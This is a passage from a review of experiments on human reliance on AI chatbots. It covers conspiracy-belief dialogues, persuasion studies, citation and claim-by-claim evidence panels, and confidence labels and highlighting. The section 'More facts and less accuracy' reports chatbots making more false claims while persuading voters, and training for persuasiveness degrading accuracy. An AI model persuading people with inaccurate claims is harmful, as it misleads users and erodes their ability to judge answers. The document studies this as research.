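Studies of conspiracy beliefs take the second approach and remove parts of the conversation to see which ones matter. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that personalised conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced 2,190 believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect was still present two months later. This was surprising because many psychologists had argued that such beliefs meet emotional or social needs and therefore resist evidence.

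The conversations differed from ordinary corrections in several ways, any of which could explain their success. They contained evidence about each person's own reasons, came from an AI that people might consider neutral, and were polite, long and interactive. The method of measuring belief may also have exaggerated the change.

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations with 1,290 people. Participants explained a conspiracy theory they believed, as in the Trump and Kirk experiments, then rated an AI model's one-sentence summary of it before and after the conversation. One group had the original kind of conversation. The other groups had versions that each changed one feature:

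- the AI informed people without trying to persuade them
- the AI tried to persuade people without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning
- the AI gave replies about half as long
- participants learned in advance that the AI would try to change their minds
- the researchers presented the conversation as a debate

Two further groups had the same conversation, but their belief was measured differently. Only removing the evidence and reasoning substantially weakened the effect. The AI in that group still told people, fluently and personally, that the theory was false, but this was not enough to produce the full effect. The comparison of chat and static text showed that a single tailored message also kept most of the effect.

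The researchers planned the experiment to detect a version that lost half of the original effect, and most of the altered versions had about 130 participants. A friendly framing or an appearance of neutrality could therefore contribute a fifth of the effect without the experiment reliably detecting it. Removing the facts also removed the reasoning, so the results can't show whether people respond to specific facts or to a well-constructed argument.

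The researchers also used language models to rate the persuasive strategies in each conversation. Belief fell more when the AI relied on factual argument than when it relied on rapport, stories or empathy. These comparisons are correlational, and the AI may have used more facts with people whose points were easier to answer.

### Changing the messenger

Another experiment kept the arguments the same but changed who seemed to be making them. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Esther Boissin and her colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief with GPT-4o. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Within each group, the chatbot used either a neutral or a more human-like tone.

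Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100, and confidence in other unsupported beliefs by about 6. Neither the label nor the tone made a measurable difference. The label convinced only some of the participants. When asked later, 45% of the "expert" group described the speaker as human and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. But according to Dolan, beliefs fell by similar amounts among people who thought they were talking to a person, so the result does not rest on the label alone.

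The source can still matter in other circumstances. Readers in the sunscreen experiment trusted a scientist more than a chatbot, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. Yet telling people that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference in the conspiracy experiment. People may discount an argument when they think its source is hostile to their side, and otherwise pay less attention to the source. Boissin cautions that her experiment doesn't show that sources never matter.

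### More facts and less accuracy

Designers can make a chatbot more persuasive by instructing it to present more facts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a December 2025 study in which almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed more than 700 issues with 19 AI models. Models told to present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence moved opinions by almost 11 percentage points, 27% more than the roughly 8.3 points achieved by models told to be as persuasive as possible.

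The extra facts were often wrong. When GPT-4o was told to rely on facts instead of tactics such as storytelling or moral appeals, the accuracy of its claims fell from about 80% to 60%. David Rand, one of the researchers, explains that a chatbot that needs many facts will eventually "run out of good ones". As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot went from making 10 claims at 80% accuracy to 25 at 60%, its false claims would rise from 2 to 10.

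A reader who took the amount of evidence as a sign of reliability would have trusted the less accurate version of GPT-4o more. This is worse for calibration than a friendly tone that appears equally in right and wrong answers, because the amount of evidence increased as accuracy fell. The reader's mistake is also more excusable, since evidence ought to be persuasive and a false statistic in the middle of a conversation looks just like a true one.

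The researchers varied the instructions, not the truth of each claim, so the study doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. Rand says they are not. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of asking for more facts. Measuring the effect on discernment would require giving people equally detailed arguments for true and false conclusions and recording how often they accept each.

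A related experiment suggests that such arguments can shift opinion in either direction. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris supporters moved almost 4 points toward Trump on a 100-point scale after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations before the 2025 elections moved opinions by about 10 points. The chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims but still persuaded people.

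Training can make the problem worse even if no one asks the model for falsehoods. In the British study, the researchers trained models on their most persuasive conversations, which were mostly full of facts. This made the models even more persuasive but, Science News reports, also made their information less reliable. A company that rewarded its chatbot for convincing people without checking the chatbot's claims could increase overreliance even if it removed every emoji and compliment.

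## Citations and claim-by-claim evidence

A false statistic in a fluent answer is easier to spot if the reader can see where it came from. Separation designs show evidence or reliability information apart from the conversational prose. The simplest is a numbered citation or link that the reader can open. A more detailed design breaks the answer into single claims and shows the source passage that supports each one. Unlike a fixed persona or tone, evidence can differ between right and wrong answers, so it could help readers tell them apart, but only if they look at it.

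### From an answer to separate claims

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a claim-by-claim interface for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers. The vaccination answer from the study of Indian health workers can illustrate how it works. If the source were an official guideline, the system would go through these steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads the source paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims. Each claim should make one checkable statement that a reader can understand without the surrounding text.
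2. For each claim, the system collects sentences from the source that could serve as evidence.
3. When a user asks a question, one model writes the answer and a second splits it into claims. The vaccination answer becomes "BCG is due at birth" and "A child who missed BCG at birth can have it up to the age of one".
4. The system picks out the source claims that are relevant to the question.
5. A model pairs each claim in the answer with a source claim that means the same thing. An answer claim with no partner counts as unsupported.
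6. A side panel shows the relevant source claims, on teal cards if the answer included them and on red cards if it left them out. A bar shows what share of them the answer covered.

If the chatbot had wrongly given the age limit as five, that claim would have no match, and the guideline's actual limit would appear on a red card.

Several of these steps use cosine similarity. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences about similar things get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b:

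Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. In step 2, PaperTrail accepts source sentences that score above 0.75. It also compares the evidence in the answer with the evidence in the source, and flags anything that scores below 0.55 as possibly unsupported.

Each step can fail. Splitting can drop a condition, so that "safe for healthy newborns" becomes "safe". When Martin-Boyle and her co-authors tested the extraction step, it recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts, but only 62% of those that an older language model had extracted from research papers. Some of the missing 38% may be the older model's errors.

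Matching can fail because similarity measures what a sentence is about better than whether it is true. For example, "BCG is due at birth" and "BCG is not due at birth" share almost all their words. PaperTrail therefore uses a language model for the final pairing of claims, but its check on the answer's evidence still relies on similarity. The researchers chose the 0.55 cut-off by trying it on five examples, and they did not report how often the matching was right.

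Omissions are harder to interpret. A red card may mean that the answer left out a serious risk, or only that the answer was short. Even a perfect match shows only that the answer agrees with the source, which may itself be wrong or out of date.

False alarms can also outnumber correct flags. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which two are unsupported, and the panel flags 80% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones. On average it will flag 1.6 unsupported claims and 1.8 supported ones, so more than half of its flags will be mistaken. A reader who checks a few may start ignoring the rest.

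### Explanations and sources

The best evidence on ordinary source links comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 Americans eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. As in the experiment with videos about language models, a fictitious chatbot called Theta answered each question, correctly half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once, and could open the links but not search the web.

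The first two columns of figures show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The other columns follow from them.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discernment | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
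| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the differences between rows matter more than the values themselves.

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The rise for right answers was not significant, but it differed significantly from the effect on wrong answers (p = .002). In signal detection terms, explanations mostly lowered the threshold for agreeing, while sources mostly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

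People followed Theta's wrong answers less often when it gave sources than when it gave only its answer, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that benefit. Participants still rated answers with both as the best justified. For wrong answers, that rating was 5.44 out of 7 with both and 3.90 with sources alone.

Explanations helped when they exposed a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

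Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. As with the verification buttons, this comparison is not randomised.

Even after opening a source, people followed the wrong answer 63% of the time. One reason may be how the researchers found the links. For wrong answers, they asked the search engine Perplexity why the answer was correct and used the pages it cited. These pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but they may not have addressed the mistake directly.

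The links may also have affected people who didn't open them. Across the experiment, offering sources raised people's accuracy when Theta was wrong from 19.5% to about 27%, although they opened a source only a quarter of the time. If the links helped only those who clicked, clicking would have raised their accuracy by about 32 points, by the method described earlier for verification buttons. Those people would then have been right only 5% of the time without sources, which is implausibly low. Seeing the links may have made some people think harder, but the margin of error is wide, and chance could explain much of this.

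### Passages and AI explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing readers only the relevant part of a document, instead of linking to all of it, would save time without hiding errors. They asked 162 Americans to judge facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

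The last three rows of the table are calculated from the reported averages, on the assumption that exactly 70% of the facts were right.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Facts accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Facts judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right facts accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
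| Wrong facts accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with an AI explanation accepted about three times as many wrong facts as people with the paragraphs. These two groups were nearly equally good at telling right facts from wrong ones, so the explanation seems mainly to have lowered the threshold for accepting a fact, as explanations did in the experiment with Theta. If half of the facts had been wrong and people had still accepted the same share of right facts and the same share of wrong ones, those with paragraphs or the full article would have judged about 82% correctly, and those with explanations about 69%.

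Irons and her co-authors suggest that paragraphs help people find information, while explanations also recommend a decision. This fits the results, but their instructions may have exaggerated the difference. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer, although its explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong one. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check.

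Accuracy on lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, was somewhat lower with the short passages than with the full article, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The researchers excluded responses from participants who hadn't opened the evidence, so almost everyone in this experiment looked at it. The results therefore show how evidence can affect people who read it.

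### Claim panels and NASA researchers

PaperTrail offers much more evidence than a link or three paragraphs. Martin-Boyle and her co-authors compared it with ordinary citations in a preregistered experiment with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Participants had PaperTrail's claim panel for one task and ordinary citations for the other, where they could click a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source passage.

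Trust in the language model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations. The difference is equivalent to 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44, p = .015). To measure reliance, the researchers compared each participant's final text with the original draft, after removing common words such as "the":

Reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer text)

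A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants' confidence in their work did not change detectably either.

The researchers describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and offer several explanations. Learning a complicated interface may have used up the attention people needed for editing. The panel may have made the system as a whole seem more trustworthy even as it made the language model seem less so. Or it may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects on editing cancelled out. They also argue that people fall back on quick judgements when checking is hard, and note that participants never learned whether their edits had improved the text.

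The first explanation has the most support. Over half of the participants mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, and participants rated it less usable than the citation interface (4.48 against 5.05 out of 7). One participant called PaperTrail cluttered on a small laptop.

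The idea that opposite effects cancelled out rests mainly on two correlations. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail trust and editing were almost unrelated (0.06). The study had only 26 participants, so the difference between these correlations is barely larger than chance would produce.

The sample is also too small to show that the panel left editing unchanged. It gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.57 standard deviations. If each person's two reliance scores were correlated at 0.5, that difference would be about 0.15 on the reliance scale, or roughly one word in seven. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from using the system properly.

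The measure counts edits whether or not they correct anything, and adding participants would not solve that problem. In a draft with 150 meaningful words, someone who finds and corrects three false figures scores 0.98 and looks almost completely reliant, while someone who rewrites 60 words for style and misses all three scores 0.60. The panel could therefore have helped people fix the most serious errors without changing the average score.

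Lower trust does not show that trust became better calibrated. The fall may partly reflect frustration with a slow, crowded screen, since participants who found PaperTrail less usable also trusted the model less, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers could have separated frustration from well-founded doubt by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many each participant corrected.

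### Citations as a sign of credibility

Readers can also trust an answer more simply because it has a citation. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults AI-generated answers taken from Google's search pages, on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them. Invented or broken links raised both as much as valid ones did.

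Participants who had links inspected the results more, clicking more often and spending longer on them, but their trust still did not depend on whether the links were valid. The average effect varied by topic and was significant for only three of the nine search questions. Li and Aral kept the answers the same and did not compare true and false ones, so their experiment shows that links raise trust, but not how links affect people's ability to tell true answers from false ones.

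Ding, Facciani and colleagues found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) that even random citations can raise trust. Their 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some answers had one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations didn't raise trust more than one did.

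Random citations led to less trust than relevant ones, but it is unclear why. Citations appeared only as numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. The rest of the time, random and relevant citations looked the same. The lower trust must have come from those few checked answers, from lingering suspicion after an earlier check, or from chance differences between the groups.

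When people checked a random citation, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking therefore seems to have removed the trust gained from an irrelevant citation. But people again chose whether to check, so the checking itself may not explain the result.

Public comparisons of chatbots give mixed results on whether users favor relevant citations. On *Search Arena* (2025), a platform where people vote between AI search answers, citations irrelevant to a claim raised an answer's popularity almost as much (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, users preferred relevant and correctly placed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that SciArena's human judges also slightly preferred answers with fewer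 but more varied citations.

Users of a site about scientific literature may be more used to checking references, which could explain the difference. But expertise does not reliably protect users from trusting AI too much. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) placed too much trust in wrong AI answers when the answers came with helpful-looking visualisations.

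### Mismatched citations and stated doubt

A chatbot could prompt people to check citations more often by admitting doubt. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested this in a pilot study with six people. Participants answered quiz questions using a chatbot that opened some answers with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a source button that led either to a page supporting the answer or to a real but unrelated page.

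Participants opened the source for 70% of answers that expressed doubt and 30% of those that did not. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers when the source matched and 16% when it was unrelated. The increase in checking is consistent with the larger experiment on first-person hedges.

The other results are less certain. Sohn and colleagues report that doubt lowered adoption more when the source was unrelated (from 60.0% to 50.0%) than when it matched (from 63.3% to 56.7%). Each group had 60 answers, so the two drops differ by two answers.

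The reported percentages also imply that when participants didn't open the source, they adopted about 99% of answers with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. They couldn't have known whether a source they hadn't opened matched the answer, so the figures may contain an error.

The experiment also separates two easily confused judgements, whether the source matches the answer and whether the answer is right. Half of the chatbot's answers were right whether or not the source matched. Rejecting an answer because its source is unrelated is sensible, but here it could not by itself help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, just as randomly placed hedges could not.

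### How often people check

Outside experiments, people seldom open the sources an AI cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary on only about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

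The researchers found similar differences after accounting for query length and form, but they did not assign summaries at random. Also, many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, need no checking, so a low click rate is not necessarily a failure.

Surveys give a much higher figure. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the 2026 *Digital News Report* found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. News readers may check sources more than people doing ordinary searches, and may also overestimate how often they check.

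Users can question an answer without leaving the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In about three-quarters of them, the user was replying to something checkable. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it, and in the rest the user carried on without visible doubt.

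This does not show that people check more than a quarter of what chatbots tell them, because Biswas and Lin counted only answers that received a reply, and many of the conversations were ones that users had chosen to share publicly. Questioning was also concentrated in some conversations, and users in the most sceptical tenth of longer ones questioned at least 70% of the answers. However, the records do not show source clicks or outside searches, so some users who carried on without questioning an answer may have checked it elsewhere.

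Asking the chatbot for confirmation is also a weak check, because the reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them answer again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

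Many answers give readers no link to a source. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the checkable answers appealed to research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% included a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because their method sometimes mistook other phrases for appeals to authority and the saved conversations may have lost links that users saw. After a rough correction for the misidentified phrases, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

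People check evidence far more when checking is easy and central to the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Explanations did not increase overreliance here, perhaps because most participants also read the evidence.

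### Evidence that nobody reads

The central difficulty with showing evidence is that it can work in two opposite ways. Readers who open it may discover a mistake, but those who leave it closed may simply take it as another sign that the answer is credible. The effect on overreliance therefore depends on how often people read it:

Wrong answers followed = r × F(read) + (1 − r) × F(unread)

Here r is the share of wrong answers for which people read the evidence. The two values of F are the shares of wrong answers people follow when they read the evidence and when they don't.

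As an invented example, suppose people follow 60% of wrong answers that have no citation, 70% of those with a citation they don't read, and 20% of those whose cited source they read. Citations then reduce overreliance only if people read the sources for more than 20% of wrong answers. If they read them 25% of the time, about as often as participants opened Theta's sources in the experiment, they will follow 57.5% of wrong answers, which is fewer than without citations. If they read them 1% of the time, as in the Google data on ordinary use, they will follow 69.5%, which is more than without citations.

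The calculation assumes that people read evidence regardless of how much they doubt the answer. If they mostly open sources for answers they were about to reject, reading will change fewer decisions, and people will need to read more to offset the harm. The Theta experiment also suggests that unread links don't always increase overreliance, so the balance may vary between designs.

Showing the relevant passage beside the answer can raise r by making the evidence quicker to read. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, showing three paragraphs instead of the full article saved people about 13 seconds per judgement, and they still caught most of the errors. A full claim panel adds more to read. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest simple links for easy questions and detailed panels for complex or disputed ones. That would save readers' effort for the answers that most need checking, but the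 system would have to identify those answers in advance.

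## Confidence labels, highlighting and removal of doubtful content

Once a system has estimated which answers most need checking, a designer can show this estimate as a label under the answer or a colour behind doubtful words, or use it to remove those words before anyone reads them. Unlike a hedge, a visual mark can point to one claim in a long answer without changing the text.

### Where the estimate comes from

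The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities the model gives its tokens (words or parts of words) as it writes. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) treats low values as a sign that the model is more likely to be making something up. To mark single words, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the logarithms of the token probabilities in each word:

Uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log-probability of its tokens)

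A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 would have an uncertainty of 0.29.

This measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. In writing "BCG is due at birth", a model might give "due" and "given" similar probabilities. Either word would be right, but the interface could still colour the chosen word as doubtful.

Another method is to prompt the model for a confidence score, though the score is often too high. A system can also generate several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree. This exposes guesses, but not mistakes that the model repeats in every answer. A system can also compare each claim with a source, as claim panels do.

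A confidence label or highlight can't be more accurate than the confidence estimate it is based on. If 40% of an assistant's wrong answers receive a "high confidence" label, a reader who knows nothing about the subject and follows the labels will accept those wrong answers.

### What people think "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied these marks through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with Americans who already used AI. The eight people interviewed, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during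 the interview.

Users can interpret a confidence label in different ways, which lead to different decisions. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and carries the label "85% confident". One user might take this to mean that 85 out of 100 such answers are right, while another might think that every such answer contains about three false claims. Someone who thinks the AI has already checked the answer may see no reason to look for false claims.

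Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high", because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. They also said that a wrong answer marked as confident would damage their trust much more than a right answer marked as doubtful.

In the survey of 1,000 adults, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. All but 39 people said they checked answers at least sometimes, but only 14 said they always did. They mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common methods, so people may want this information but not think to ask for it, or may not believe the reply.

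### Six designs and 5,151 people

Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. The answer appeared in one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
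- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

Participants who saw a high-confidence mark rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence mark rated it at 3.62. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was almost exactly the same (3.77 against 3.62). Even with a low-confidence mark, the average rating was well above the middle of the scale.

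Warren and colleagues assigned high and low marks independently of whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows how much people heed a mark but not whether an accurate mark would improve calibration. The effect of the marks did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

As a rough projection, if the two effects simply add up, a mark that was always correct would widen the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to 0.30. The AUC of the ratings would rise from about 0.55 to 0.59, still close to chance (0.5). People might heed the marks more after learning that they were reliable, but each participant saw only one mark and so had no chance to learn this.

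The choice of design mattered even less, explaining no more than about 0.4% of the variation in any rating, and the designs often did no better than having no indicator. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, percentages produced the lowest trust, significantly below small labels and source icons, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages.

These differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Their trust ratings then depended mainly on correctness, with a gap of 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. This is only weak evidence against confidence marks, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right.

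Trust fell by 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Warren and colleagues found that confident errors caused especially large falls, and suggest that designers should prefer cautious marks. But these falls may have been larger partly because high-confidence marks had made people more favourable at the start, so they had further to fall. Too many cautious marks would also have the same drawbacks as too many hedges.

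### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested marks based on a model's real estimates of its uncertainty. They gave 192 Americans eight difficult medical questions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, half of which were correct. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each argument. A third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no marks. Everyone could open links or search the web.

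| Marks | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discernment | Sensitivity (d′) | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.31 | 0.90 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.30 | 0.87 | 64.6% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 0.31 | 1.02 | 64.8% |

Shading single words significantly raised overall agreement, by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so it seems to have lowered people's threshold for agreeing. The researchers call the shading a form of local reassurance, perhaps because people took unshaded words as confirmed. None of the marks significantly improved accuracy. The bar for the whole answer seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily explain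 it.

By contrast, people who saw the diagram of arguments opened links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marks, and they searched the web less. They did not agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that studying the diagram replaced outside checking. If so, a detailed display of uncertainty can distract people from better evidence.

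The three designs differed in the源 of their confidence estimates and in their appearance, as well as in how finely they marked the answer. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two used numbers the model generated when prompted, and a bar looks very different from a diagram. The researchers also deliberately kept the model's overconfident estimates. The study is therefore a fair test of marks that current systems could easily produce, but a poor guide to what accurate marks could achieve.

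Highlighting uncertain words had the opposite effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answers. One group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. Another group saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. The table covers only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

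| Added to the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 0.10 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.14 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.27 |

Highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 percentage points, but people also followed correct advice 14 points less often. Only the drop in overreliance was statistically significant, but the two drops were similar in size, which suggests that highlighting mainly made people more reluctant to change their answers.

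A second task, guessing the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, gave clearer evidence of underreliance. When the advice was better than people's own guess, highlighting reduced the share who almost fully adopted it from 47% to 30%. When the advice was worse, the share fell from 32% to 23%. People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

The disclaimer worked better than highlighting on the logic questions, which is surprising because disclaimers achieved little in other experiments. This result may not generalise, since the task had only two logic questions and the disclaimer brought no overall improvement on the jars. Still, Bo and colleagues show that a more detailed mark isn't necessarily more useful. An improbable word is also a weak clue to a logical mistake, because a model can produce a bad argument in very predictable language.

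In both experiments, marking words changed people's willingness to agree more clearly than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The effects on agreement went in opposite directions, possibly because Bo and colleagues had people commit to an answer first, while the medical participants had no recorded answer. A coloured word could have given Bo's participants a reason to keep their answer.

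Colour can also make an answer look better supported. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in a question to the places where the AI's reasoning uses them. These highlights don't mark doubt, and reasoning that uses every fact in the question can still reach the wrong conclusion. The highlights helped people recognise right answers (84.5%, against 78.8% without highlights) and saved them nearly a quarter of their time. But people became worse at spotting wrong answers, recognising only 54.8% of them.

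### Removing doubtful claims or making them vague

Highlighting doubtful content can correct undeserved trust when it points to real errors. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that people who had rated a faulty answer as accurate trusted the model less after coloured scores exposed its mistakes. The researchers wrote both the answer and the scores, so they controlled how accurate the scores were. Participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase according to its score.

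*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) reports a later experiment on whether readers need to see doubtful claims at all. The 148 participants, all employees of the researchers' company, each read four short biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. On average, 43% of the claims in a biography were false. Human annotators had already labelled every claim as true or false, so the marking of doubtful claims was close to perfect.

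Some participants saw the biographies unmarked, some saw doubtful claims highlighted in orange, and some saw reliable claims highlighted in blue. In a fourth version, a pair of dots in brackets replaced each doubtful claim. A fifth version made the doubtful claims vague, so that "before moving to Paris in 1950" became "before moving to another country in the 1950s". A language model wrote the vague versions, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

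After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was true. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. The last column of the table shows how strongly they agreed that they understood when the AI might be wrong.

| Doubtful claims | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Perceived correctness (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Understood when it might be wrong (1 to 5) |
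|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% | 3.26 |
| Highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% | 3.69 |
| Left plain, reliable claims in blue | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% | 3.37 |
| Removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% | 3.12 |
| Made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% | 2.97 |

Trust was significantly higher when doubtful claims were removed or made vague than in any of the three other versions. Participants also judged significantly more statements correctly with these two versions than with orange highlighting, though not significantly more than with unmarked text. They accepted fewer false statements when doubtful claims were made vague than when the text had orange highlighting. How often they rejected true statements did not differ significantly between versions.

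Orange highlighting did badly even though its marks were almost always right. Some people may have taken the colour as emphasis. People also opened Wikipedia for only 37% of the highlighted biographies, compared with 58% of the unmarked ones, although chance could explain that difference.

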